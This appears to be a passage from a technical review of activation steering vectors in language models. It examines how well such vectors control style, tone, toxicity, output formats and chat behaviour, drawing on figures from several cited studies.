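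Taken literally, the theory is too strict. A map whose output always lies along one direction could not return Paris for France and Rome for Italy, as models do with ordinary task vectors. The layers of a real model evidently add much that the simplified model lacks. Another, simpler explanation for the failures is that the mixed tasks require a conditional rule, and averaging may blur its two halves. Either way, the limit concerns what the vector contains, so injecting the same vector more times would not remove it.

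The natural remedy is to use several vectors, but their placement seems to matter. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* placed a separate vector at every arrow in prompts that still contained examples. With one example in the prompt, Llama-13B's accuracy on the mixed tasks rose to 61.8%, from 60.4% with a single vector. With four examples, it rose from 70.4% to 72.5%. All these vectors act before the answer begins, and the answers are short.

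The sub-task vectors had a much larger effect because the experimenter inserted each one at the point in the output where it applied. That is possible for a record with three fixed fields, because the experimenter knows their order in advance. In a summary or a radiology report, the order of the content depends on the article or the image, so someone would first have to build a method for choosing which vector to insert at each step.

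## How well do the vectors control formality, style and toxicity in open-ended text?

A constant vector should sustain a style more easily than exact content. The same push towards formal wording suits almost every sentence of a letter, whereas marking parts of speech or filling in a record takes different information at each step. The text already written also helps maintain the style.

Scoring for style also tolerates more errors than scoring for mathematics. Suppose a model gets each of 20 sentences right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. A mathematical solution needs all 20 to be right, which happens about 12% of the time. A letter would probably still pass as formal with 15 formal sentences out of 20, and the model gets at least 15 right about 99% of the time. So style may look easy to control partly because of how researchers score it.

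On the other hand, the model has many chances to drop a property that must reappear in every sentence. A single early injection works poorly for such a property, as the weak results for informal text under first-step injection showed. Most of the experiments on open-ended text apply the vector throughout generation, so they test whether constant steering can change a whole output and what side effects it has.

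### In-context and function vectors on each other's tasks

Liu and colleagues designed in-context vectors to shift style and tone, while Todd and colleagues designed function vectors for tasks such as producing antonyms. Brumley and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on both kinds of task, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. They used four word tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capitals) and two tone tasks (rewriting a toxic sentence as a civil one and turning a complaint into praise).

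GPT-4 wrote respectful versions of the toxic sentences, which gave 1,057 pairs. For the complaint pairs, it shortened 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews to 25 words or fewer and wrote a positive counterpart to each. The steered model received a sentence in a question-and-answer template, with no request to paraphrase it. A classifier judged whether the output was safe or positive, but not whether it kept the sentence's meaning. Brumley and colleagues don't state how long the outputs were.

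Each kind of vector did better on the tasks it was designed for. Function vectors won on all four word tasks. On capitalisation, for example, they reached 97.1%, against 66.5% for the best in-context vector and 28.8% without a vector. In-context vectors won on both changes of tone:

| Measure | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs, toxic sentences | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
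| Distinct words, toxic sentences | 83.2% | 82.1% | 47.4% |
| Positive outputs, complaints | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Distinct words, complaints | 97.2% | 96.9% | 75.8% |

The falling share of distinct words suggests heavy repetition. These in-context vectors came from the template that had worked for capitalisation, but here they often produced broken text. For one toxic sentence, the output was only a repeated answer marker, and for another it was the phrase "However, the law" repeated. Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs that met a minimum level of word variety, and they counted a vector only if at least 60% of its outputs met it. The success rates of 96.2% and 86.5% therefore exclude the worst outputs, which may be a large share of the total.

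Building the vectors from plain pairs of sentences, as Liu and colleagues do, made the text much more fluent and the steering somewhat weaker, though still better than with function vectors. Vectors built from different samples of the same number of pairs, added at the same strength, had vastly different effects on sentiment.

At its best, the method changes the tone and keeps the subject. One reviewer complained about a car rental firm's prices and clueless staff, and the steered model reversed both complaints, though in only eight words: "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!"

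The two kinds of vector may be less specialised than these results suggest. Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength and the number of examples for in-context vectors but not for function vectors, which they added at the layer that had worked best on word tasks. Moving the function vector to a middle layer raised its average success on tone changes by about 10%, and using two middle layers raised it by up to 21%.

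They also found that function vectors work well where a few attention heads have a large causal effect, as with capitals, and badly where no such heads exist, as with detoxification. They say this is because a few heads don't control broad behaviour. The selection procedure may also be part of the cause, because it selects heads that make the correct answer more probable, and a civil reply can begin in many ways.

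### Style needs room to show

Subramani and colleagues changed the sentiment of single sentences using the difference between average vectors for positive and negative reviews. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, extended this approach to more styles and to answering questions. They used restaurant reviews for sentiment, Reddit comments for six emotions, and lines of Shakespeare paired with modern versions for writing style. Each style vector is the average activation over texts in that style minus the average over all the other texts. They added these vectors to layers 18–20 of Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant.

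They also tried a slower method based on the sentence-recovery vectors of Subramani and colleagues, training a separate vector for each sentence and averaging the results. Training took about 150 hours each for the reviews and Shakespeare. Recording activations took at most eight hours per collection, and the resulting vectors steered sentiment more strongly.

Konen and colleagues tested the vectors on 49 subjective prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork, and 50 factual ones, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. Sentiment shifted on the subjective prompts, more easily towards positive than towards negative, but hardly moved on the factual ones. If the whole answer is a painter's name, the model has almost no choice of words for the vector to influence.

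The effect of a formality vector also depends on the prompt. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, built one from pairs like "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Before testing whether it could also change images, they checked its effect on text from UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates both. The vector changed little when the model described a bowl of fruit. When the model wrote an email inviting a friend to dinner, steering in one direction produced an opening with "Hey", while steering equally strongly in the other produced "Dear" and "I am writing to extend a warm invitation". Across twenty messages to friends, contractions fell from 49 to 0.

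*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) is the widest test of which styles a vector can produce. The researchers built 36 vectors for writing preferences, from formal tone to rhyme, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For each preference, the model answered general questions with instructions either to show the trait or to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the two sets' average hidden states over all answer tokens. The researchers chose the layer and strength that produced the most of the trait while keeping coherence, as scored by a judge model, at 75 or more out of 100.

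Six traits ranked among the ten best in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The six that ranked among the ten worst in both were tweet style, third-person perspective, question-and-answer structure, rhyme, if-then phrasing and screenplay style. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that vectors work best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble a model's usual output, and worst for unconventional devices that appear only in parts of the text.

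That only partly supports the claim about spread-out properties. Formal tone and rhyme fit it well, but third-person perspective runs through an entire text and still steered badly, and capitals for emphasis affect a few words and steered well. Familiarity explains some of these cases better, because assistants often write bullet points and rarely write screenplays.

How precisely the model has to place the trait may also matter. Subbiah and colleagues define emphasis as putting *some* words in capitals, so the model can satisfy the definition at any of dozens of positions. Rhyme requires the last words of two particular lines to match. A constant push can make capitals more likely everywhere, but it can't specify which word would complete a rhyme. On this reading, rhyme is closer to the translation and arithmetic tasks than to formality, even though it counts as style.

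### When the tone changes the facts

Changing a text's sentiment without making it less accurate is harder than changing its formality. Summaries show this best because a reader can check them against a source. The largest such test, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025), steered topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability in 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarized a chat conversation in one sentence (at most 50 tokens), a news article in three (150) or a scientific paper in ten (300).

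Braun and colleagues averaged the difference in last-token activations over 100 pairs of texts. The averaging version of the in-context vector is calculated the same way, although Braun and colleagues added their vector only in middle-to-late layers. Their findings are therefore fairly good evidence about in-context vectors too. No evidence this good is available for function vectors, which they leave to future work.

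The vectors shifted topic, sentiment and readability on every dataset and at every model size. At strengths above about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the target. They sometimes made up happy events that were not in the article when pushed towards positive sentiment, and unpleasant details when pushed towards negative sentiment. At still higher strengths, the models just repeated words associated with the target.

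Steering sentiment led to far more fabrication than steering readability did. A summary can state nearly any fact in simpler words, but if an article contains only bad news, there is no good news to report, and the vector still makes cheerful words more likely.

Changing the register of a summary can also change its claims. For a news article about the US debt ceiling, the ordinary summary from Llama-3.2-3B reports a warning that the country will cause an economic disaster *unless* it finds a plan. With a vector and a prompt for complex language, the model dropped the condition and wrote that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity". The same passage uses a form of "precipitate" four times, so the push towards rare words seems to have narrowed the vocabulary as well.

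Zeng and colleagues saw something similar in their emails. At high strength, the formality vector turned an apology for a noisy party into a claim that "the noise was not my fault".

Readers may not notice such changes in open-ended writing. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) asked models to continue neutral fragments and steered them towards fear. The fragment "Keep in mind this" led to a programming tutorial without a vector, but to a walk in dark woods after a bear attack with one. A classifier gave the steered text a fear probability of 0.98. That counts as complete success because the test had no source to contradict, whereas an equally drastic change of subject in a summary would be a complete failure.

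How strongly a vector can be applied before the text degrades depends on the property and the model's size. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, overlap with the reference summaries stayed level for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell steadily beyond that range. For toxicity, it dropped sharply at strengths above 1. Larger models' output stayed coherent and faithful at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones.

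### Vectors against plain instructions

A user who wants a cheerful summary can simply ask for one. Braun and colleagues compared the two approaches by adding an instruction to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged each property. These are the average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama, which has 1 billion parameters:

| Property | Vector at −2 | Vector at −1 | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Vector at 1 | Vector at 2 |
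|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Difficulty of the text | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the vector has about the same effect as the instruction. Its effect is much larger only at strength 2, where text quality starts to decline. Doubling the strength also made the text harder to read, which is the opposite of the intended effect. These results come from the model in which vectors look best. Instructions became more effective as models grew, and in the larger models the two methods were about even. Instructions also barely reduced text quality.

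Combining an instruction with a vector gave the best results. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, an instruction plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved sentiment about as far as the vector alone did at 1.5. If damage grows with the square of the strength, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for small strengths, a third of the strength should cause about a ninth of the damage. The advantage disappears at higher strengths. When steering topic in one of the Qwen models, the combination hurt the summaries more than the vector alone did once the strength passed 1.

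Two other comparisons favoured vectors more. When Konen and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B to answer "in a positive manner", its answers barely changed. Eshraghi and colleagues found that even sparse steering beat a carefully written prompt in five of six settings. But the outputs in their paper, such as an invented continuation of a chat log, appear to come from base models, which often continue an instruction instead of following it. For an ordinary request about tone to a current assistant, an instruction is the natural first choice, with a weak vector as a supplement.

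### New tasks and several styles at once

Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking. They then used the vectors on tasks a user might want done, generating 125 summaries and 100 emails based on news stories, forum posts, paper reviews and similar sources. They don't report the length of these texts.

Many vectors had much less effect on the new tasks than on the original questions. The drop was larger for summaries than for emails, perhaps because a summary is impersonal and leaves less room for a personal style. Second-person narration and a structure with headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, one of the worst-performing traits on the original questions, became much stronger on the new tasks. A vector's success on one kind of prompt evidently does not reliably predict its success on another. Some of the change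 may come from the scoring, however, because a different judge model with a different scale rated the summaries and emails.

Personal style usually consists of several traits. For example, one simulated user in the email tests wants a formal tone, alliteration, intense emotion and second-person narration in the same message. Subbiah and colleagues tried five ways of adding two vectors at once, including applying them at different layers and averaging them. Every method lowered trait expression by at least 15 points out of 100, and the worst lowered it by 40.

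The methods that kept each vector's own tuned strength also made the text less coherent, with Qwen's coherence scores ranging from 37 to 48. Scaling the vectors to equal length before averaging them kept Qwen's coherence at 76 or higher, but one trait tended to dominate the other. With four vectors, the text from most methods showed the requested traits so weakly that the judge's average score was zero or negative on a scale from −2 to 2.

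### Detoxification

Toxicity is the most thoroughly tested of these properties and the one whose results depend most on a single instrument. Most studies use the Perspective API, a Google service that scores text from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the text is as likely to be toxic as not, and judgements at this threshold agree with human raters 88% of the time. Google updates the service, so scores from different years aren't comparable. Toxicity classifiers are also known to be biased against text that mentions identity groups.

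Toxicity tests usually take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that tend to provoke offensive continuations. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses these prompts and the Perspective API to compare four vector methods with its own. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compares vector methods with current alternatives. Each model continued 1,199 of the most provocative prompts three times, generating 20 tokens (about 15 words) each time.

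As alternatives to the vectors, DExperts, GeDi and RAD change the probabilities of the next token instead of the hidden states. DExperts uses one model trained on civil text and another trained on toxic text. GeDi uses a model that estimates how likely each token is in toxic and non-toxic text. RAD uses a reward model that rates partial continuations.

Saglam and Kalogerias's method, TIDE, changes only the prompt's input embeddings. It makes small random changes to them, generates a continuation for each change, and measures the continuation's toxicity. From these scores it estimates which direction lowers toxicity, then moves the embeddings slightly that way. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5, which takes about three rounds on average.

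The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The toxicity column shows the score of the most toxic of each prompt's three continuations, averaged over all prompts. A larger GPT-2 model computed the perplexity.

| Method | What it changes | Worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| Toxification Reversal | Activations | 0.334 | 32.1% | 6.63 |
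| DeStein | Activations | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| DExperts | Token probabilities | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| GeDi | Token probabilities | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, weaker setting | Token probabilities | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, stronger setting | Token probabilities | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | Prompt embeddings | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

DeStein, which steers with vectors, reached the lowest toxicity of the methods compared, but it also had the highest perplexity, at twice the original level. RAD's stronger setting reduced toxicity almost as much and raised perplexity less. Vectors can therefore remove most toxicity from short continuations, but they have no clear advantage over the alternatives.

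TIDE's figures somewhat overstate its performance. It uses the same scorer during generation that is later used to evaluate it, and it continues until the score is acceptable, so an almost perfect pass rate is close to guaranteed. When Saglam and Kalogerias evaluated it with a different classifier, it still outperformed the alternatives at similar perplexity. TIDE takes about nine seconds per prompt, compared with one for RAD.

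Saglam and Kalogerias also tested models newer than GPT-2 (2019), but not with the two vector methods, which their developers had tailored closely to GPT-2. Eshraghi and colleagues did test vectors in newer models. They steered LLaMA 3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity in continuations of up to 128 tokens and scored the text with a RoBERTa classifier. Their steering direction combines ten sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on toxic prompts than on harmless ones.

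In the Llama model, adding the vector at a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction from adding it at every token. Fear and sadness required steering about 70% of the tokens to reach three quarters of the full effect. In Gemma, steering fewer tokens also kept perplexity and repetition lower.

One published example shows how small a detoxification success can be. Two continuations of a chat log were nearly identical, except that the unsteered model ended with a swear word and "depressed", and the steered model ended with "im so tired of this". The classifier gave the unsteered version a toxicity score of only 0.17, below the usual threshold for toxic text. An average reduction in score includes many changes of this kind.

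Repetition is a particular danger here, because repetitive text has little content and is therefore rarely offensive. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports word variety for eight steering methods on the same kind of prompts in Falcon-7B. Without steering, the share of distinct words was 0.807. One method, which adds a difference of averages, lowered it to 0.638, while six of the other seven stayed between 0.79 and 0.81. So detoxifying text with a vector doesn't have to make it repetitive. But the methods can't be ranked on variety alone, since a vector that has no effect also preserves it.

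Steering *towards* toxicity is much harder in models with safety training. Braun and colleagues got toxic summaries only at strengths above 2, and these were mostly loops of offensive words. At moderate strength, they got coherent toxic text only when they also prompted the model for it. Similarly, brief injections worked best when they pushed a model towards behavior its training already encouraged.

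### How far into the text the effect lasts

None of these studies scored the effect at different positions in the text, so we don't know whether it persists in any of them, even in the longest outputs, which were summaries of up to 300 tokens. Some of the results provide indirect evidence, though.

The count of contractions by Zeng and colleagues is the most encouraging result. Twenty messages contained 49 contractions without the formality vector and none with it. If the 49 were spread evenly, about twelve would have been in the last quarters of the messages, so on this one marker the effect lasted to the end. But the messages were probably short, since Zeng and colleagues limited the texts in their main experiments to 96 tokens, and a message can become chatty without using contractions.

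Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at any token where the hidden state already lay further towards the target than the average positive example. If the text already written could sustain the property alone, this should not have weakened the effect. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, it reduced the damage to the text but weakened the effect in most cases. For sentiment, the effect fell by 0.12 on news articles and 0.09 on scientific papers, but did not fall on chat conversations. Longer summaries may therefore rely on continued steering, but the variation between summaries was larger than these differences.

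Eshraghi and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of early steering directly, by steering only a window of 32 or 64 positions at the start of a sequence. At the same nominal rate of 50%, steering random tokens raised the probability of fear about twice as much as steering the 32-position window did. The two methods apply the 50% differently, which could explain the gap. One steers half the tokens in every text, while the other steers the window in half the texts and leaves the other texts untouched. Even if steering the window worked just as well in the texts that received it, its average effect across all texts would be half as large. When they gave both methods equal amounts of steering, the better one depended on the task.

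## Can the vectors hold an output format to the end of an answer?

Output formats are better than style for measuring persistence because format rules are exact. A program can check whether an answer parses as JSON, or find the first capital letter in an answer that should be all lowercase. A passed check is stronger or weaker evidence of persistence depending on which part of the answer determines the format.

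The opening tokens determine some formats almost completely. After "1." or an opening brace, the text already makes a second item or a closing brace likely, so a vector may need to affect only the first token or two. A boxed final answer after a page of mathematics is a harder test of an early injection, because the opening of the solution may not show how the last line should be formatted.

Other rules apply to the whole output. If each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule to write only in lowercase, about 90% of 100-token answers will comply, but only 61% of 500-token answers. Avoiding a banned word also gets harder as the text grows, while including a required word gets easier because it only has to appear once. To meet a length limit, the model has to decide when to stop based on how much it has already written.

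### A set final line after the reasoning

Zhu and Zhu used two tasks to test a format required at the end of an answer. Both tasks use MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and require the solution to end with a line that begins "The answer is". IF-Boxed requires the answer inside the typesetting command that draws a box, while IF-Plain requires it in plain text.

For each format, they ran 50 problems with and without an instruction to use the format, averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token in each case, and took the difference between the two averages as the vector. They chose the layer and strength on another 50 problems and tested on the remaining 400, using the same four models as in their safety and tone experiments. Solutions could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

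A judge model accepted a solution only if it ended with the required line. The same words inside the reasoning didn't count. This check didn't cover whether the answer was correct, so Zhu and Zhu measured accuracy separately.

Injecting the vector at only one or five positions, before any reasoning, often kept much of full steering's control over the format and preserved accuracy better, though full steering gave stronger control in some cases. Steering controlled the format of plain answers more strongly than a written instruction did, but the instruction worked well for boxed answers. Zhu and Zhu plot these comparisons without stating the percentages, so the size of the differences is known only roughly.

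They suggest that the models may box mathematical answers by default. If they are right, IF-Boxed is a weak test of the vector, because the models would tend to box their answers anyway. IF-Plain is a much better test because it requires a format that goes against the default.

The success on plain answers is the best evidence so far that a single early injection can affect something the model writes much later. In the tense experiment of Klerings and colleagues, by contrast, an injection one token too early failed. However, the prompt in that experiment contained examples that called for an exact copy, while nothing in a mathematics problem calls for a boxed answer.

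The cached state may not have carried the effect to the end of the answer. A vector for plain answers might also make the reasoning plainer, with less typesetting, and the model might then write a plain last line to match the earlier text. Running the same solutions with and without the steered cache would separate these explanations. Accuracy also matters, because the selection rule allowed settings that reduced it by up to a fifth on the tuning problems.

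### Vectors for written format rules

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of format vectors. It uses IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instructions that a program can check. Like Zhu and Zhu's, its vectors come from the difference a written instruction makes to the model's activations at the last prompt token, not from worked examples. Earlier research had found that models drift away from instructions as they write, so the researchers added each vector at one layer and at every position, and their results therefore apply to continuous steering.

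For formats, they set the strength separately at each token, much as Herbster and colleagues did when steering to a target:

c = z̄ − h·u

Here h·u is the projection of the current hidden state onto the vector (scaled to length 1), and z̄ is the average projection on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 8, the rule adds 5 along the vector to a state whose projection is 3 and subtracts 2 from a state whose projection is 10. Unlike Herbster and colleagues' method, it corrects states that overshoot as well as those that fall short. *Steer Like the LLM* points out that a real instruction doesn't bring every state to the same projection.

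Stolfo and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models on 163 format prompts. Without the instruction, the models met the format by accident about 10% of the time. The vectors raised this to about 30%, while written instructions alone raised it to 60–90%. The vectors therefore closed about 25–40% of the gap to written instructions, a little more than Kwon and colleagues' map did on translation and summaries. Using a vector together with the written instruction clearly helped in two of the four models.

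Results varied widely between formats. Vectors did best on letter case, where they beat the written instruction in Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma. Steering the model the same way at every step suits a rule that applies to every word. It works poorly for a title in double angle brackets, because the model has to open the brackets once and then write the title. Some vectors made the model repeat the bracket.

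None of the vectors for a required closing sentence helped without the written instruction. The required sentence differed from prompt to prompt, so a vector averaged over many prompts couldn't contain it. The failure comes from what the vector contains rather than how long its effect lasts, and it doesn't conflict with Zhu and Zhu's result, where the last line always had the same form.

For JSON without a written instruction, Stolfo and colleagues found no layer that helped in three of the four models. One of the three was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, in which Xie later got almost perfect compliance. Xie also compared the vector with single sparse-autoencoder directions:

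| What the model received besides the request | JSON | All lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
| Written instruction | – | 80.0% |
| The word "JSON" at the end of the prompt | 67.1% | – |
| Best single autoencoder direction | 43.9% | 92.2% |
| Difference-of-averages vector | 97.6% | 95.6% |

Every JSON output with the vector began with "fastjson". An ordinary parser would reject that output, so the check must have been lenient, which may explain part of the disagreement with Stolfo and colleagues. Putting "fastjson" into the prompt worked less well than the vector, so the vector seems to contribute more than the opening word here. In Xie's mathematics experiments, by contrast, a single opening word did almost as well as the vector.

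The result doesn't extend to every use of JSON. Any valid structure passes Xie's test, but Tikhonov and colleagues' single vector made almost no difference when each record needed three particular fields.

A model can also keep to a format while the content gets worse. With the vector for capitals, Phi-3 wrote a numbered list about a film villain entirely in capitals, but its later items alternated between the same two sentences about her redemption. GPT-4o scored quality by answering yes-or-no questions about the answer, and the share of yeses fell from 1 to 0.4. On average, the vectors reduced quality only slightly, about as much as adding the instruction in words did.

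Stolfo and colleagues had tried to screen out such loops by rejecting any layer that produced outputs with suspiciously low perplexity. But the screening outputs stopped at 384 tokens, while the test outputs could reach 2,048, so the screen could miss loops that start late.

### Length and banned words

For length, Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions such as "Be concise". When they asked Phi-3 for a film plot, a higher strength gave a shorter answer:

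| Strength | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The single sentence at strength 40 still contains the dream, the fight and the superpower that the prompt asked for, so the vector evidently made the model plan a shorter answer rather than just cutting off a long one.

A vector can make an answer short more easily than it can make it an exact length. Suppose the vector gives the model the same probability p of stopping after each sentence. The probability of stopping after exactly four sentences is then p(1 − p)³, which is never more than about 11% (at p = 0.25). To stop at four more often, the model has to keep track of how many sentences it has written, and a vector that stays constant can't supply that count.

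Stolfo and colleagues left the written instruction in the prompt when they tested numerical limits, so the instruction supplied the number and the vector strengthened its effect. The conciseness vector improved compliance with "at most n sentences" for every n from one to five. Vectors for exactly n sentences significantly improved compliance in four of the five cases. In radiology reports, where the right length varies from case to case, Wu and colleagues had to train the model to stop.

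Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors from instructions not to use a given word, but many of these vectors made the word more likely. For example, the vector for avoiding "fish" promoted "fish" and fragments resembling "aquatic". An instruction has to mention the word it forbids, and the mention seems to affect the vector more than the prohibition does. They got better results by building a vector for including the word, from 20 unrelated prompts, and subtracting it.

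In one example, a user asks how to document something in a business program and forbids the word "step". With the written instruction alone, the model writes "By following these steps". When the vector is also subtracted, it refers to a "comprehensive guide" instead. Stronger subtraction removed more of the banned words but gradually lowered quality. The score measures only whether a word occurs anywhere in an output of up to 1,024 tokens, so it can't show whether violations become more common towards the end.

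Some newer work keeps the written instruction and strengthens it. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steers the cached keys and values of the instruction's tokens. Because the instruction is still present, this approach can't show whether a vector can replace it.

### Several constraints at once

Real requests often combine a language, a length and a format. Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 for two constraints at once by adding each vector at its own best layer, and compliance with both improved. The result was far worse in a larger test by Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, which combined 15 constraints on language, word count, letter case and number of sentences. Their baseline was standard steering vectors built from contrasting examples.

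In their own method, Radevski and colleagues train an input embedding for each constraint, so that placing it after the prompt affects the model's predictions in the same way as the written instruction. They train another embedding, which works like the word "and", to join the constraint embeddings. The table gives the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that met every constraint. The harder combinations include at least one constraint that was held out when training the joining embedding.

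| Method | Two constraints | Two, harder | Three | Three, harder | Quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% | 4.9 |
| Trained embeddings | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% | 4.9 |

The quality column covers only responses that met the constraints, so even the few successes with steering vectors were nearly worthless as answers. This suggests that combining the vectors damaged the text itself. Each vector might still work alone, but the single-constraint comparison doesn't include steering vectors.

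The trained embeddings provide better evidence about persistence. With them, Qwen3-8B followed single constraints 92.0% of the time, against 91.7% with written instructions. Each embedding occupies one position before the answer, so it can influence later tokens only through the cache and the text already written. One position can evidently hold a rule about length or letter case, at least for answers of up to 256 tokens. Like the prompt-only vectors of Bao and colleagues, the embeddings required training, in this case on 50,000 examples per constraint.

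Vectors made for other purposes can also disrupt an output format. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) used IFEval to test a vector that makes models express the values requested in a prompt. At strength 4, Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.2%, and its accuracy on format rules fell from 52.9% to 34.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 28.5% to 29.2%. A vector that promotes compliance in general therefore can't replace one made for the particular format.

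### Keeping to the format of a conversation

Chat is also a format, in which the assistant answers, ends its turn with a special marker and waits for the user. Base models haven't been trained to do this reliably, and they often write the user's next message too.

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to use vectors to supply the format. Its author trained vectors for every layer of Qwen3-4B-Base by gradient descent on example conversations and left the model's weights unchanged. These differ from the usual task vectors, which are extracted from a model's activations on worked examples. The best-performing versions used three vectors per layer, or about 276,000 trained numbers in all.

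With these vectors, the base model answered questions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. With one set, trained on 1,250 conversations and applied at 1.5 times its original strength, the model typically lasted six to eight exchanges before it began to invent further turns. The author estimated this range from use rather than measuring an average. The model broke down sooner when the user sent similar requests in a row, such as one sum after another.

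The model's main weakness was in ending its turns, and the training may have contributed. The author trained the vectors to predict the user's messages as well as the assistant's, which rewards the model for continuing with a user turn after a reply ends. Training examples were also limited to 256 tokens, so the later exchanges were probably longer than anything the vectors had been trained on. The breakdown therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors' effect had faded.

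Increasing the strength didn't solve the problem. At three times the original strength, the model tended to answer in Spanish, and beyond about four times, it ended its turn without writing a reply.
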